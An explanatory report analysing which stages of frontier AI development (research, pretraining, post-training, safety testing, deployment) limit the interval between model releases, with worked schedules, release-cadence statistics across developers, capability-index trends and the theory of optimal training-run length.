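# Whether training, evaluation, safety work and deployment limit the pace of frontier AI releases

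## How a frontier model gets from research to release, and what makes one stage the limit

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are among the best-known families. Each release follows a long series of steps: researchers look for improvements, the developer trains the model on a large computer, staff test it and build protections around it, and the developer then releases it to users. Through 2025 and into 2026, the leading developers released new models at ever shorter intervals, until several of them held back models or training runs in the second half of 2026.

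A developer can start its next model before finishing the current one, so the longest stage often does not determine the interval between releases. A stage can take a long time without delaying releases if several models can go through it at once.

Leading companies publish little about how long each stage takes them. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had unusually close access to one of them for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Detailed timelines exist for smaller, open models, and these show how the work fits together but are a poor guide to how long it takes at the frontier.

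### The stages

Researchers start by choosing the training data, network design and training method. They test ideas on small models, because a full-size trial would tie up the machines they need for the real run. The computing power used for these trials is called experiment compute. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The largest model has 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but the team developed its recipe on models with 7 billion or fewer. Small models score no better than chance on harder mathematics and coding tests, so researchers can't use those scores to tell good ideas from bad ones. The team got around this partly by measuring the probability a small model assigned to the correct answer, which can improve well before the model can produce that answer itself.

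Research mainly takes people's time, then chips, and has no natural end date. It also overlaps with nearly every other stage, so the data team, for example, can keep working during a training run. In November 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the work to a relay race in which each team improves its own segment, and said that a new model takes in all of their improvements at once (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*).

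Pretraining is the first and longest training run. The training program adjusts the model's parameters using a vast collection of text, images and other material until the model captures the broad patterns in it. The result is called a base model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Chips are the scarce input at this stage. A pretraining run that fills a cluster, which is a large group of linked chips, leaves no room for a second, and splitting the cluster between two models slows both. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished version. Pretraining in the broad sense took about 47 of those days, including restarts after crashes, on up to 1,024 chips.

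The base model can continue a piece of text, but it makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful one. Developers train it further on worked examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Bengio and colleagues say this stage needs a moderate amount of computing power and a lot of labour, although artificially generated training data has begun to reduce the labour. Developers repeatedly train, test and adjust the model until they are satisfied with the results.

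Ettinger and colleagues had to run each part of Olmo's post-training several times, since theory gives little help in choosing the settings. They trained on worked examples for 36 hours, testing four learning rates (how far each step changes the model) side by side, then spent about 12 hours on evaluation and on merging and confirming versions. The final reinforcement learning took roughly five days, including at least one lost to unstable machines.

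A stage can use little computing and still take many days, so a chart of computing use will understate its effect on the schedule. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes another small open model, whose whole training process took about 250,000 chip-hours. Post-training used about 4,000 of those, less than 2%, but it took around 10 days, compared with 23 for pretraining and 8 for the two shorter phases between them. That is roughly a quarter of the total time if the phases ran one after another.

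Developers evaluate a model to learn how capable it is and whether it is dangerous. To judge the danger, they check it against capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's own policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Evaluation needs specialists, some of them from outside the company, and chips to run the model through long tasks. In the public records that miclchen collected with an AI model's help for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, outside testers had between three working days and several weeks with a model before release. Much of the work can start during training, using saved copies of the model called checkpoints, but results from an early checkpoint may not hold for the version that users get.

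Safeguards are the protections around the model: filters that block harmful requests or answers, account monitoring, and limits on who may use which ability. Engineers can build a filter while the model is in training, but they cannot find out how well it works with that model until the model is nearly done, so this stage tends to overlap with testing.

Internal deployment, the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, often begins before any public release. It requires chips to run the model and rules about what the model may access. Its start date matters because the staff who get the model first are building its successor. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reported from METR's assessment that Anthropic had completed three unreleased models in 2026, one in July, one in August to September and one in September to October.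 According to the same assessment, the productivity gains that Anthropic's employees described came from unreleased models. Work on the three models must have overlapped unless each took only a month or two. The dates don't show whether each had its own pretraining run or whether they shared a base model.

Public release comes last. Engineers have to make inference (running the trained model to answer requests) efficient enough for large numbers of people, connect the model to products and find the chips to serve it. Some developers begin with staged access, releasing the model to selected users first or withholding some of its abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and the chips behind them, notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the public announcement, so a release date is a late and imprecise guide to when a developer had the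 model.

Some releases skip most of this sequence. After publishing its model, the Olmo team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1, with no new pretraining. Commercial developers can do the same with a base model they already have, and the length of pretraining then does not limit how soon they can release the new version.

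### Latency, throughput and the limiting stage

A developer's speed can be measured in two ways. Latency is the time one model takes to go through all the stages, from start to release. Throughput is the number of models released in a given period. Throughput determines the average release gap, which is the time between successive releases. A developer that releases four models a year has an average gap of three months, whether each model took six months or two years to make.

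In a hypothetical schedule, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic rather than taken from a real company, research takes 4 months, pretraining 3, post-training 2, testing and safeguards together 1, and rollout half a month. The latency, or total time from the start of research to the end of rollout, is 10.5 months.

Suppose now that the developer has three research groups, so that it can prepare up to three models at once, while every later stage handles one model at a time and has its own staff and chips. Pretraining of the second model can start on the day the cluster has finished with the first. The calendar, in months from the start, looks like this:

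| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research begins | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Pretraining begins | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Post-training begins | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Testing and safeguards begin | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Rollout begins | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Public release | 10.5 | 13.5 | 16.5 |

A model leaves every 3 months although each one takes 10.5, and on average three and a half models are in progress at any moment. The cluster is never idle; every other stage has slack. In general, the smallest sustainable gap is the largest value, over all stages, of

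time in the stage ÷ number of models that the stage can handle at once.

Research is the longest stage here, at 4 months per model, but three groups working in parallel bring the average down to 1.3 months. Pretraining takes 3 months per model, so it limits how often models can be released. With only one research group, research would be the limit, and the cluster would be idle one month in four.

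The limiting stage is the only one that would reduce the time between releases if it were shortened for every model. The time between releases is the right measure because shortening almost any stage would make each individual release earlier. If halving the time for testing and safeguards brings models A, B and C out two weeks earlier, at months 10, 13 and 16, the releases are still 3 months apart. They would remain 3 months apart even if testing took no time.

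If the developer instead halves pretraining to 1.5 months, the gap between releases shrinks only to 2 months, because post-training, at 2 months per model, becomes the limit. Doubling the speed of the slowest stage thus produces only 50% more releases. If the developer then hires a second post-training team, the cluster is again the only limit, and the gap falls to 1.5 months. A claim that some stage is "the bottleneck" can therefore be correct one year and wrong the next because somebody acted on it.

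The schedule assumes that every stage has its own chips, which may not hold. Real developers run trials, pretraining, post-training and inference on machines that are partly interchangeable. If post-training needed the whole pretraining cluster, each model would occupy that cluster for 5 months, so the gap between releases would also be 5 months. Halving either pretraining or post-training would then shorten the gap. When two stages both pass the test in this way, the limit is the resource they share, in this case the cluster. The Olmo sequence comes close to this pattern. Leaving research aside, a team that repeated it on the same cluster without overlap would need about 56 days for each model and would release one about every 56 days.

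Testing a checkpoint during post-training overlaps stages of one model and shortens its latency, while researching model B as the cluster trains model A overlaps work on two models and shortens the gap between releases. Bengio and colleagues observe that the steps of development often overlap in practice, so any sequence of separate stages, including the invented one above, is a simplification.

### Amdahl's law

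Much of the interest in the pace of AI comes from the prospect that AI systems will do more and more of the research themselves. A rule from computing is useful for judging what that can achieve. In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented an argument about machines with many processors: if only part of a task benefits from a speed-up, the other part soon dominates the total. In its usual form the law reads

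speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and s is the factor by which that part gets faster.

In the invented schedule, research is the longest stage, taking 4 of 10.5 months, so p is about 0.38. If research went ten times as fast, the formula would give an overall speedup of 1 / (0.62 + 0.038), or about 1.5. Research would take 0.4 months and the other stages would still take 6.5, so latency would fall from 10.5 months to 6.9. Even instantaneous research would leave 6.5 months. The gap between releases would not change, because the cluster would still need 3 months for each model. Each model would arrive earlier and might be better, but the lab would not release models more often.

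The same reasoning applies within a stage. Research is partly thinking and writing code, and partly waiting for trial runs to finish. If waiting took up half of the 4 months, making only the thinking and coding ten times faster would cut research to 2.2 months and latency to 8.7 months.

The law is weak for forecasting because it holds the other stages constant. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023 that they need not stay constant. He considered a future in which AI could do all of the research. If that research found improvements that made training 10,000 times as effective, a developer could use them in a training run of the usual three months. It could also stop after one month, give up a factor of about 3, and have a model with most of the benefit two months earlier. He added that some improvements, such as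 better prompts and better software around the model, need no retraining. With both the faster research and his one-month run, latency in the invented schedule drops to 4.9 months and the gap drops to 2 months, the limit set by post-training.

This is a fair objection to careless use of the formula, but it doesn't show that faster research translates directly into faster releases, since the gain depends on a developer choosing shorter training runs over stronger models. Davidson thought retraining would slow progress a lot under the methods of the time, and he considered the computing power that experiments need an even stronger objection.

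### Delays that overlap and delays that feed back

Suppose the developer in the example adds one month of testing before each public release. Models A, B and C then come out at months 11.5, 14.5 and 17.5. These and all later models arrive one month later than they would have otherwise, but the delay doesn't grow, because the cluster and the research groups carry on with the next model while the testers work on the current one.

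The extra month has a different effect if it comes before the developer's own staff may use the model to help build the next one. This wait is called a feedback delay. In the extreme case, research on each model cannot begin until the previous model is available as an assistant. Research, pretraining and post-training together take 9 months, so new models become available inside the company at months 9, 18, 27 and 36. A one-month wait before internal use moves those dates to months 10, 20, 30 and 40. The fourth model is four months late, and the delay grows by another month with each generation.

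No developer is in quite that position, because researchers can keep working with the older model during the wait. What they lose is the difference between the two assistants. If the new model would let them work r times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w months costs

w × (1 − 1/r)

months of progress. For a wait of one month and an r of 1.25, the loss is a fifth of a month, or about six days. For an r of 2 it is half a month. The extreme case above is what the formula approaches when r becomes very large and the old model is next to useless by comparison. A feedback delay therefore costs little while AI gives modest help with research, and the same rule becomes steadily more expensive as that help improves, without anyone changing a word of it.

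The lost progress may not delay releases. In the three-group schedule, research has enough slack to absorb a loss of a few days. The developer might also start the next model on time with fewer improvements, in which case the model would be less capable than it would otherwise have been, but its release date would not change.

This is why the timing of a safety check matters so much. In the invented schedule, a month of testing between internal use and public release only shifts the release dates, but a month between the end of training and internal use can slow each later generation, even if the same people run the same tests.

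### Limits that come from the work and limits that someone chooses

The length of a stage can depend on people's decisions as well as on the work itself. A pretraining run takes three months because it needs a certain number of operations and the chips can perform only so many per second. But a company may also choose to wait a fixed time between finishing a model and using it, a law may require notice before release, or a marketing department may delay a launch to coincide with a conference. Davidson hoped that people would insist on approving certain decisions about ethics, safety or legality, which could slow down an otherwise automated research process. He thought such caution could be a very sensible bottleneck.

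A delay is a choice, rather than a result of unfinished work, if the developer could end it today without doing anything more to the model. For example, a developer could release a finished, tested model before its planned date, but it would still have to complete any unfinished training.

Many real delays depend on both the work required and the developer's standards. Suppose testing turns up a serious fault that takes two more months of post-training to repair. No decision makes the repair go faster, but a looser standard would have let the developer release the model without it. Amodei's 2024 account also involves both. He wanted safety testing to be rigorous and automatic, so that it would happen as fast as it could "without compromising on rigor". Better tools can shorten the testing, but the developer still chooses how rigorous it is.

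The halving question can also reveal a limit that the developer has chosen. Suppose the developer in the example adopts a rule of at most one release every four months, although the cluster could deliver a model every three. Halving the time spent on pretraining, post-training, testing or research would then leave the gap between releases at four months. When halving each stage in turn makes no difference, the interval comes from a decision or from something outside the process, such as customers who will not switch models more often. Removing the rule would shorten the gap only to three months, because the cluster is the next limit.

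## What counts as the pace of releases

The length of the gap between releases depends on which releases are counted. Developers sell models in several sizes, update them between major versions, and often announce a model before most customers can use it. The simplest measure of pace counts every release from every developer. A narrower one counts only a single developer's flagships, meaning its most capable general models. Others count only models that overtake all rivals on some overall score. Another measure is how much capability the best models gain in a year. For 2025 and 2026, the gap ranges from a day and a half to more than a year depending on the measure, and the pace is rising by some measures but not by others.

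### Every release from every developer

In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (SOTA means "state of the art"), the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) counted about 20 new models a month from the major developers since November 2025, with no upward or downward trend. His data came from the catalogue of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models.

In *The Release Clock*, Anthony Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagship releases from seven developers between March 2023 and mid-July 2026. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Segreto left out image and video models, and he counted versions of a model launched on the same day as one release. These choices explain most of the difference between his eight-day gap and Tunguz's gap of a day and a half. Their trends don't strictly contradict each other, since Tunguz's sample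 covers only nine months.

Segreto warns that much of the trend he reports comes from more companies entering the market. If four developers each release a model every 60 days, a new one appears every 15 days on average. With eight such developers, the average gap is 7.5 days, even though none of them releases models faster. An industry-wide count is therefore weak evidence of what limits a developer.

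### The flagships of one developer

Segreto's figures for individual companies still show a large change. Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 over the same periods. Google's gap widened in 2026.

Excluding point releases, the smaller updates between major versions, roughly doubles the most recent of these figures. *Plotting AI model release cadence* (SwiftAlerts, 2026) leaves them out so that a developer can't improve its score by issuing more version numbers. In the year to June 2026, it counts six releases for Anthropic, or one every 61 days, and five for OpenAI, or one every 73 days. SwiftAlerts' averages cover a full year and Segreto's most recent ones cover half a year, but Segreto's averages for all of 2025 are also shorter than SwiftAlerts'.

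OpenAI's releases show how the measured pace depends on which models are counted. Its main models over 13 months were GPT-5 (7 August 2025), GPT-5.2 (11 December), GPT-5.4 (5 March 2026), GPT-5.5 (23 April), GPT-5.6 Sol (9 July) and GPT-6 Astra (3 September). That list omits GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released on 12 November 2025.

| OpenAI releases counted | Gaps in days | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
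| Whole-number versions only | 392 | 392 |
| Main models without GPT-5.1 | 126, 84, 49, 77, 56 | 78 |
| Main models with GPT-5.1 | 97, 29, 84, 49, 77, 56 | 65 |

In the middle row, OpenAI's gap had shrunk from 126 days to 49 in three releases by April 2026, but the next gap was 77 days. Adding GPT-5.1 splits the first gap into 97 and 29 days, so the shortest gap comes near the beginning and the downward trend largely disappears. Whole-number versions show a clear acceleration, since 877 days separated GPT-4 from GPT-5, but two gaps are weak evidence of a trend.

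At least one of the gaps also reflects a decision by management. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, 2025). According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then paused less central projects and moved teams onto the company's main models. GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3. A developer can evidently bring a release forward in response to a rival, at least once and at the expense of other work.

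Anthropic's release pace depends on which models count as flagships. The company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026), Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, with gaps of 84 and 69 days. But it also sells a cheaper line called Opus, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes Opus 5 as better than Fable 5 at many tasks. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 both came out between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. Counting them gives five releases in 153 days and reduces the average gap from 77 days to 38.

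This ambiguity can affect how people judge a company. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described OpenAI as having fallen behind its rivals' pace, although OpenAI had just gone 56 days between main models, its second-shortest gap in the middle row of the table. The criticism makes more sense if both of Anthropic's lines count.

### Models that take the overall lead

Counting record-setting models avoids arguments about version numbers, but it requires a common score. The usual choice is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. A single benchmark would not stay useful for long because, according to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The leading models then all score close to the maximum, and the test can no longer distinguish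 them. The index links old benchmarks to new ones through models tested on both.

hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains that the calculation uses item response theory, a statistical method also common in the scoring of school exams. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test together, choosing the values that best fit all the known results. It can cope with missing results, so a model doesn't have to take every test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a closely related index of mathematical ability:

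chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a equal to 1, a model whose ability matches the difficulty answers correctly half the time. A model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and two units above, 88%.

Epoch then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other. Epoch says 8 points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

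GPT-4 led this index for about a year. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and from then until June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* attributes the finding to Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest time in the lead, at just over three months.

A model typically stays ahead for seven weeks, but its developer often stays ahead for longer. In Epoch AI's list of record models, for example, o3 is followed by o3-pro, both from OpenAI. Globaia, a group that publishes data visualisations, counts only the occasions when the record passed from one developer to another. It finds 12 in the same index, even though its count starts almost a year earlier, with GPT-4's release.

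Some changes of lead are also too small to be certain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record from o1 on 31 March 2025, with a score of 144.6 against 142.7, and lost it to o3 after 16 days. Epoch's 90% confidence intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1 overlap, with Gemini's starting at 142.6 and o1's ending at 143.7, so the order of the two could be wrong. ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 took the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026 with a score of 161 against 160.

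Tunguz excluded small steps by counting only new records on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index that beat the old one by at least three points. The median gap between these records was about three and a half months, roughly twice the median stay at the top of Epoch's index, which combines a different set of tests. That gap and his flat count of 20 models a month come from the same catalogue over the same nine months.

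The choice of index can also decide whether a model counts as a record-setter. GPT-6 Astra set a record on the ECI, but the day after its launch Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it second on its own index, behind Fable 5.1.

### Capability gained per year

The annual gain on the ECI has been much steadier than any of the gaps. According to Epoch AI's analysis of record-setting models, the best score has risen almost linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. Epoch had earlier dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated that the best score rose about 90% faster afterwards. Aigazine reports that this estimate was based on rates of 8.1 points a year before the acceleration and 15.3 after.

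OpenAI's main models stayed close to this line. The score rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in 392 days, or about 16 points a year. The rate is the same whichever row of the OpenAI table is used, because adding GPT-5.1 changes neither the first model nor the last.

If capability grows at a steady rate, more frequent releases bring smaller improvements. At 15 points a year, a model released 126 days after its predecessor should be about 5 points better, and one released after 49 days about 2 points better. The Decoder describes this pattern in the succession of ECI leaders, with more frequent but smaller jumps than in the time of GPT-4 or the first reasoning models.

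OpenAI's gains per release were less regular. The three releases from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 added roughly 8 points in total, and the next two added about 9, although they came at shorter intervals on average. Individual scores are uncertain by a few points, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI sped up. But it does mean that one can't infer the size of an improvement from the time between releases.

More frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is, as Epoch points out in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by one point a month, and the company releases its newest version every six months. The public model is 6 points behind the internal one just before each release, and 3 points behind on average. If the company switches to monthly releases, the average lag falls to half a point. The public record gains an extra 2.5 points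 during the switch, although research has not sped up. Someone who plots the best available score for each day could mistake this gain for an acceleration. A plot with one dot per record model has a related problem, because periods with many releases contribute more dots and so have more influence on the fitted curve.

Epoch corrects this by drawing a straight line from each record model to the next and taking a value for each day from that line. In the example, the line rises 6 points over six months before the switch and 1 point per month after it, so the slope is constant and the false acceleration disappears. The interpolated values correspond to models that nobody could use on those dates, so they can measure progress in capability but not what customers had available.

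The acceleration of 2024 still appears after this correction. Epoch prepared its data in four ways, one of them with interpolation, and reached the same broad conclusion each time. Progress sped up on the ECI, on an index of mathematics tests, and on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch cautions that the three measures showing acceleration concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Other abilities may have improved more slowly.

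The ECI's rate of growth changed once, in 2024, and has stayed about the same since. Over the same two years, Segreto's gaps between releases for OpenAI and Anthropic kept halving or nearly halving. Developers therefore seem to have increased the number of releases mostly by dividing a steady rate of improvement into smaller steps. Segreto suspects the same, that developers stopped saving improvements for an annual flagship and began releasing them in between, a change they can make only once.

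In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that does not require release dates. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that it published the perplexity of its base models over time and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. The measure would cover models that a company has trained but not released. It would miss improvements from post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Epoch lists heavier use of reinforcement learning among the changes that coincided with the acceleration of 2024.

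### Releases from September to November 2026

The three largest developers all released models close together in autumn 2026. Some models first appeared weeks before ordinary customers could use them.

| Model | First announced or available to selected users | Generally available |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 1 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | by the following week |
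| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 22 September |
| Gemini 4 Argon | about 1 October | about 14 October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 10 November |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 9 November |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November | 12 November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | between 9 and 19 November | between 9 and 19 November |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | 18 November |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model as available to paying subscribers and developers, and Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) dates the launch to 9 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new Astra with Fable 5.2, so Astra should have come out no earlier than that date. Zvi's *AI #195* reported early reactions to it on 19 November. That puts the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra at 67 to 77 days, longer than the 56-day gap before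 GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in between but withheld it, releasing only the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol around the start of October.

Whether GPT-6.2 Astra ever took the lead also depends on the index. Zvi puts it level with Fable 5.2 on the ECI and three points behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came about four weeks after Argon, whether the gap is measured between announcements or between general releases. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* put the gap at two weeks and presented it as a sign of shorter upgrade cycles, but those two weeks run from Argon's general release to Carbon's announcement. When Google announced Carbon, only selected cybersecurity specialists could use it, as Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026) reported. In *AI #192*, Zvi complained that he had an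 announcement and no model to try. Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026) dates Carbon's general release to 10 November.

Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts four Gemini 4 models in roughly seven weeks, an average of 16 days apart. Hydrogen is the small, fast model of the family, and Jagran Josh describes Neon as an adaptation of Carbon, so the four models were hardly separate generations. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, about 317 days after Gemini 3, the first model of its generation.

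Even so, Gemini 4 came sooner than some outsiders had expected. In July, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the company was training it. Based on past releases, 9to5Google (2026) expected a launch in November or December. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, gave a median date of 15 June 2027 for general availability of the flagship version, with a 10% chance of release before 15 March that year. If Carbon is that flagship, Google released it seven months before the median date.

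### Release cadence as a sign of self-improvement

On 19 June 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, suggested using the release record as evidence about AI research. He argued that a developer whose AI systems can improve themselves, even in a very limited way, should release models and products more and more often. He thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI.

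SwiftAlerts tested the claim with its count of major releases. From early 2023 to mid-2026, Anthropic's annual rate roughly tripled and OpenAI's more than doubled. Google's was flat until a burst in the second quarter of 2026, DeepSeek's was steady, and Meta's declined. The pattern matched Mollick's description, but SwiftAlerts called it "a proxy, not proof", because more money, better management or a decision to release more often would produce the same curve. The counts are also small, so one release more or fewer changes a rate of five or six a year by about a fifth.

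The case has weakened further since then. Google released four models in seven weeks, while OpenAI's gap between main models grew. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited the pace partly to researchers and models "working hand in hand", so one could keep Mollick's principle and add Google to the list. But adding a company whenever its releases bunch together doesn't distinguish self-improvement from other explanations, such as competition. GPT-5.2 is a documented case of a release that management hurried to answer a rival.

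Release dates can also fail to reflect self-improvement, because developers sometimes use unreleased models internally, as Anthropic did in 2026, and faster research may show up in those models first.

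## How long training takes and whether it sets the interval

Pretraining is the obvious candidate for the limiting stage, because a single run can fill a developer's largest cluster for months. If every release needed a run of its own, releases could come no faster than the cluster completed runs. The length of a run follows from an identity:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × duration

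Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that the run achieves. If 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, run at 40% utilisation for 90 days, they perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. Twice as many chips would finish the same work in 45 days if utilisation stayed at 40%.

Developers rarely publish all of these terms. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that OpenAI trained the model on 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but a chip count alone doesn't show whether the run took, for example, three weeks or nine months.

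A developer that adds chips to its cluster can finish training sooner or train a bigger model. The leading developers mostly chose bigger models, and also let their training runs get longer. Epoch AI examined 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute at the time, and found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5).

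Total training compute grew 4.8-fold a year, while the length of training runs grew 1.4-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Epoch credits longer runs with about a third of the growth in compute. The share seems smaller when calculated from Epoch's own rates. Growth factors multiply, so the share has to be calculated from their logarithms, and ln 1.4 is 21% of ln 4.8. Most of the growth came from more chips, faster chips and better use of them.

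### The longest run worth starting

Training runs can't get longer indefinitely, because a developer that starts later has better chips and methods. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) expresses this as a formula. It assumes a developer with a fixed budget and a fixed deadline who buys all the chips for a run on the day it starts. Waiting gets the developer more computing power per dollar but leaves less time to train.

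Let L be the length of the run in years, and let the computing power that a dollar buys grow at a continuous rate g. (This is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so chips that get 1.35 times better each year have a g of 0.30.) Chips bought L years before the deadline are worse than those on sale at the deadline by a factor of e^(−gL). The total compute per dollar is therefore proportional to

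L × e^(−gL)

The derivative with respect to L is (1 − gL) × e^(−gL), which is zero when

L = 1/g

The same result follows from considering one extra day. Starting a run of L years a day earlier makes it longer by a fraction 1/(365L), but its chips are worse by a fraction g/365. These effects cancel when L is 1/g, so starting earlier helps only if the run is shorter than that.

Sevilla and colleagues used an estimate that chips' performance per dollar doubles every 2.46 years, which makes the growth rate g 0.281 per year. With hardware progress alone, the best length for a training run is 3.55 years, which hardly restricts developers. Progress in algorithms shortens the best length, because its growth rate adds to that of hardware. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute, and a developer largely settles the training recipe at the start of a run, so one that starts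 later also gets a better recipe.

| What improves while the developer waits | g | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware at 1.32x a year | 0.281 | 3.55 years |
| The same, with algorithms at 1.7x a year | 0.82 | 14.6 months |
| The same, with algorithms at 3x a year | 1.38 | 8.7 months |
| Hardware at 1.35x, algorithms at 3x | 1.40 | 8.6 months |

The 1.7 figure comes from a 2020 study of image recognition, and Sevilla and colleagues already suspected that some kinds of progress were faster. The last row uses the inputs from Epoch AI's newer analysis and reproduces its published result. Those inputs are uncertain, especially algorithmic progress, which could be from 2x to 6x a year, so Epoch gives an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months for the ceiling. If runs keep lengthening at the old rate, they will reach 8.6 months around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

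Growing budgets are another reason to start a run later. Including them cut the 2022 estimate of the best run length from 14.6 months to 6.5. Epoch leaves them out of its newer figure because a developer can add newly bought chips to a run in progress instead of waiting for the money. A case that Sevilla and colleagues added to their article in May 2026 weakens that reasoning. With chips added during the run, their original growth rates give 10.2 months, well short of 14.6. Much of the computing then happens late in the run, after the new chips arrive, so starting early adds little compute and commits the whole run to older algorithms. The same formula gives about six and a half months with Epoch's current rates for hardware and algorithms and budgets growing 2.8-fold a year, as in the 2022 estimate.

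These lengths are soft limits, because L × e^(−gL) is nearly flat around its peak. By the same deadline, a run half the best length delivers 82% of the maximum, and a run twice the best length delivers 74%. When total training compute grows 4.8-fold a year, growth makes up an 18% loss in about six weeks. A developer might well accept that loss to have the cluster free for another four months.

### Whether developers choose run lengths this way

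The formula describes developers' behavior poorly. New chip designs arrive every year or two, so a developer that delays a run by a month usually gets the same chips. Developers also don't insist on the newest chips. Epoch AI studied the five chip designs since Nvidia's V100 that had dropped out of frontier training, and found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it.

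This objection was serious when hardware was the main reason to wait, but it matters much less now that algorithms account for most of g. Even if hardware didn't improve at all, the best length for a training run would still be 10.9 months with algorithmic progress of 3x a year.

The treatment of cost is harder to defend. The formula counts the full price of the chips as a cost of the run, but the developer keeps the chips and can use them for the next model, for experiments or for customers. A developer that rents chips has the opposite incentive to the one in the formula. As Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge, it should wait until shortly before the deadline and then rent a huge number of chips for a short time. In practice it couldn't take this very far, because a run can use only so many chips efficiently and only so many are available to rent.

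Past run lengths don't fit the theory well either, because they grew 1.4-fold a year. If g is constant, the best length is constant too, so developers who had always chosen it would have kept their runs about the same length, or shortened them as algorithmic progress sped up. It seems more likely that developers began far below the ceiling and lengthened their runs for other reasons.

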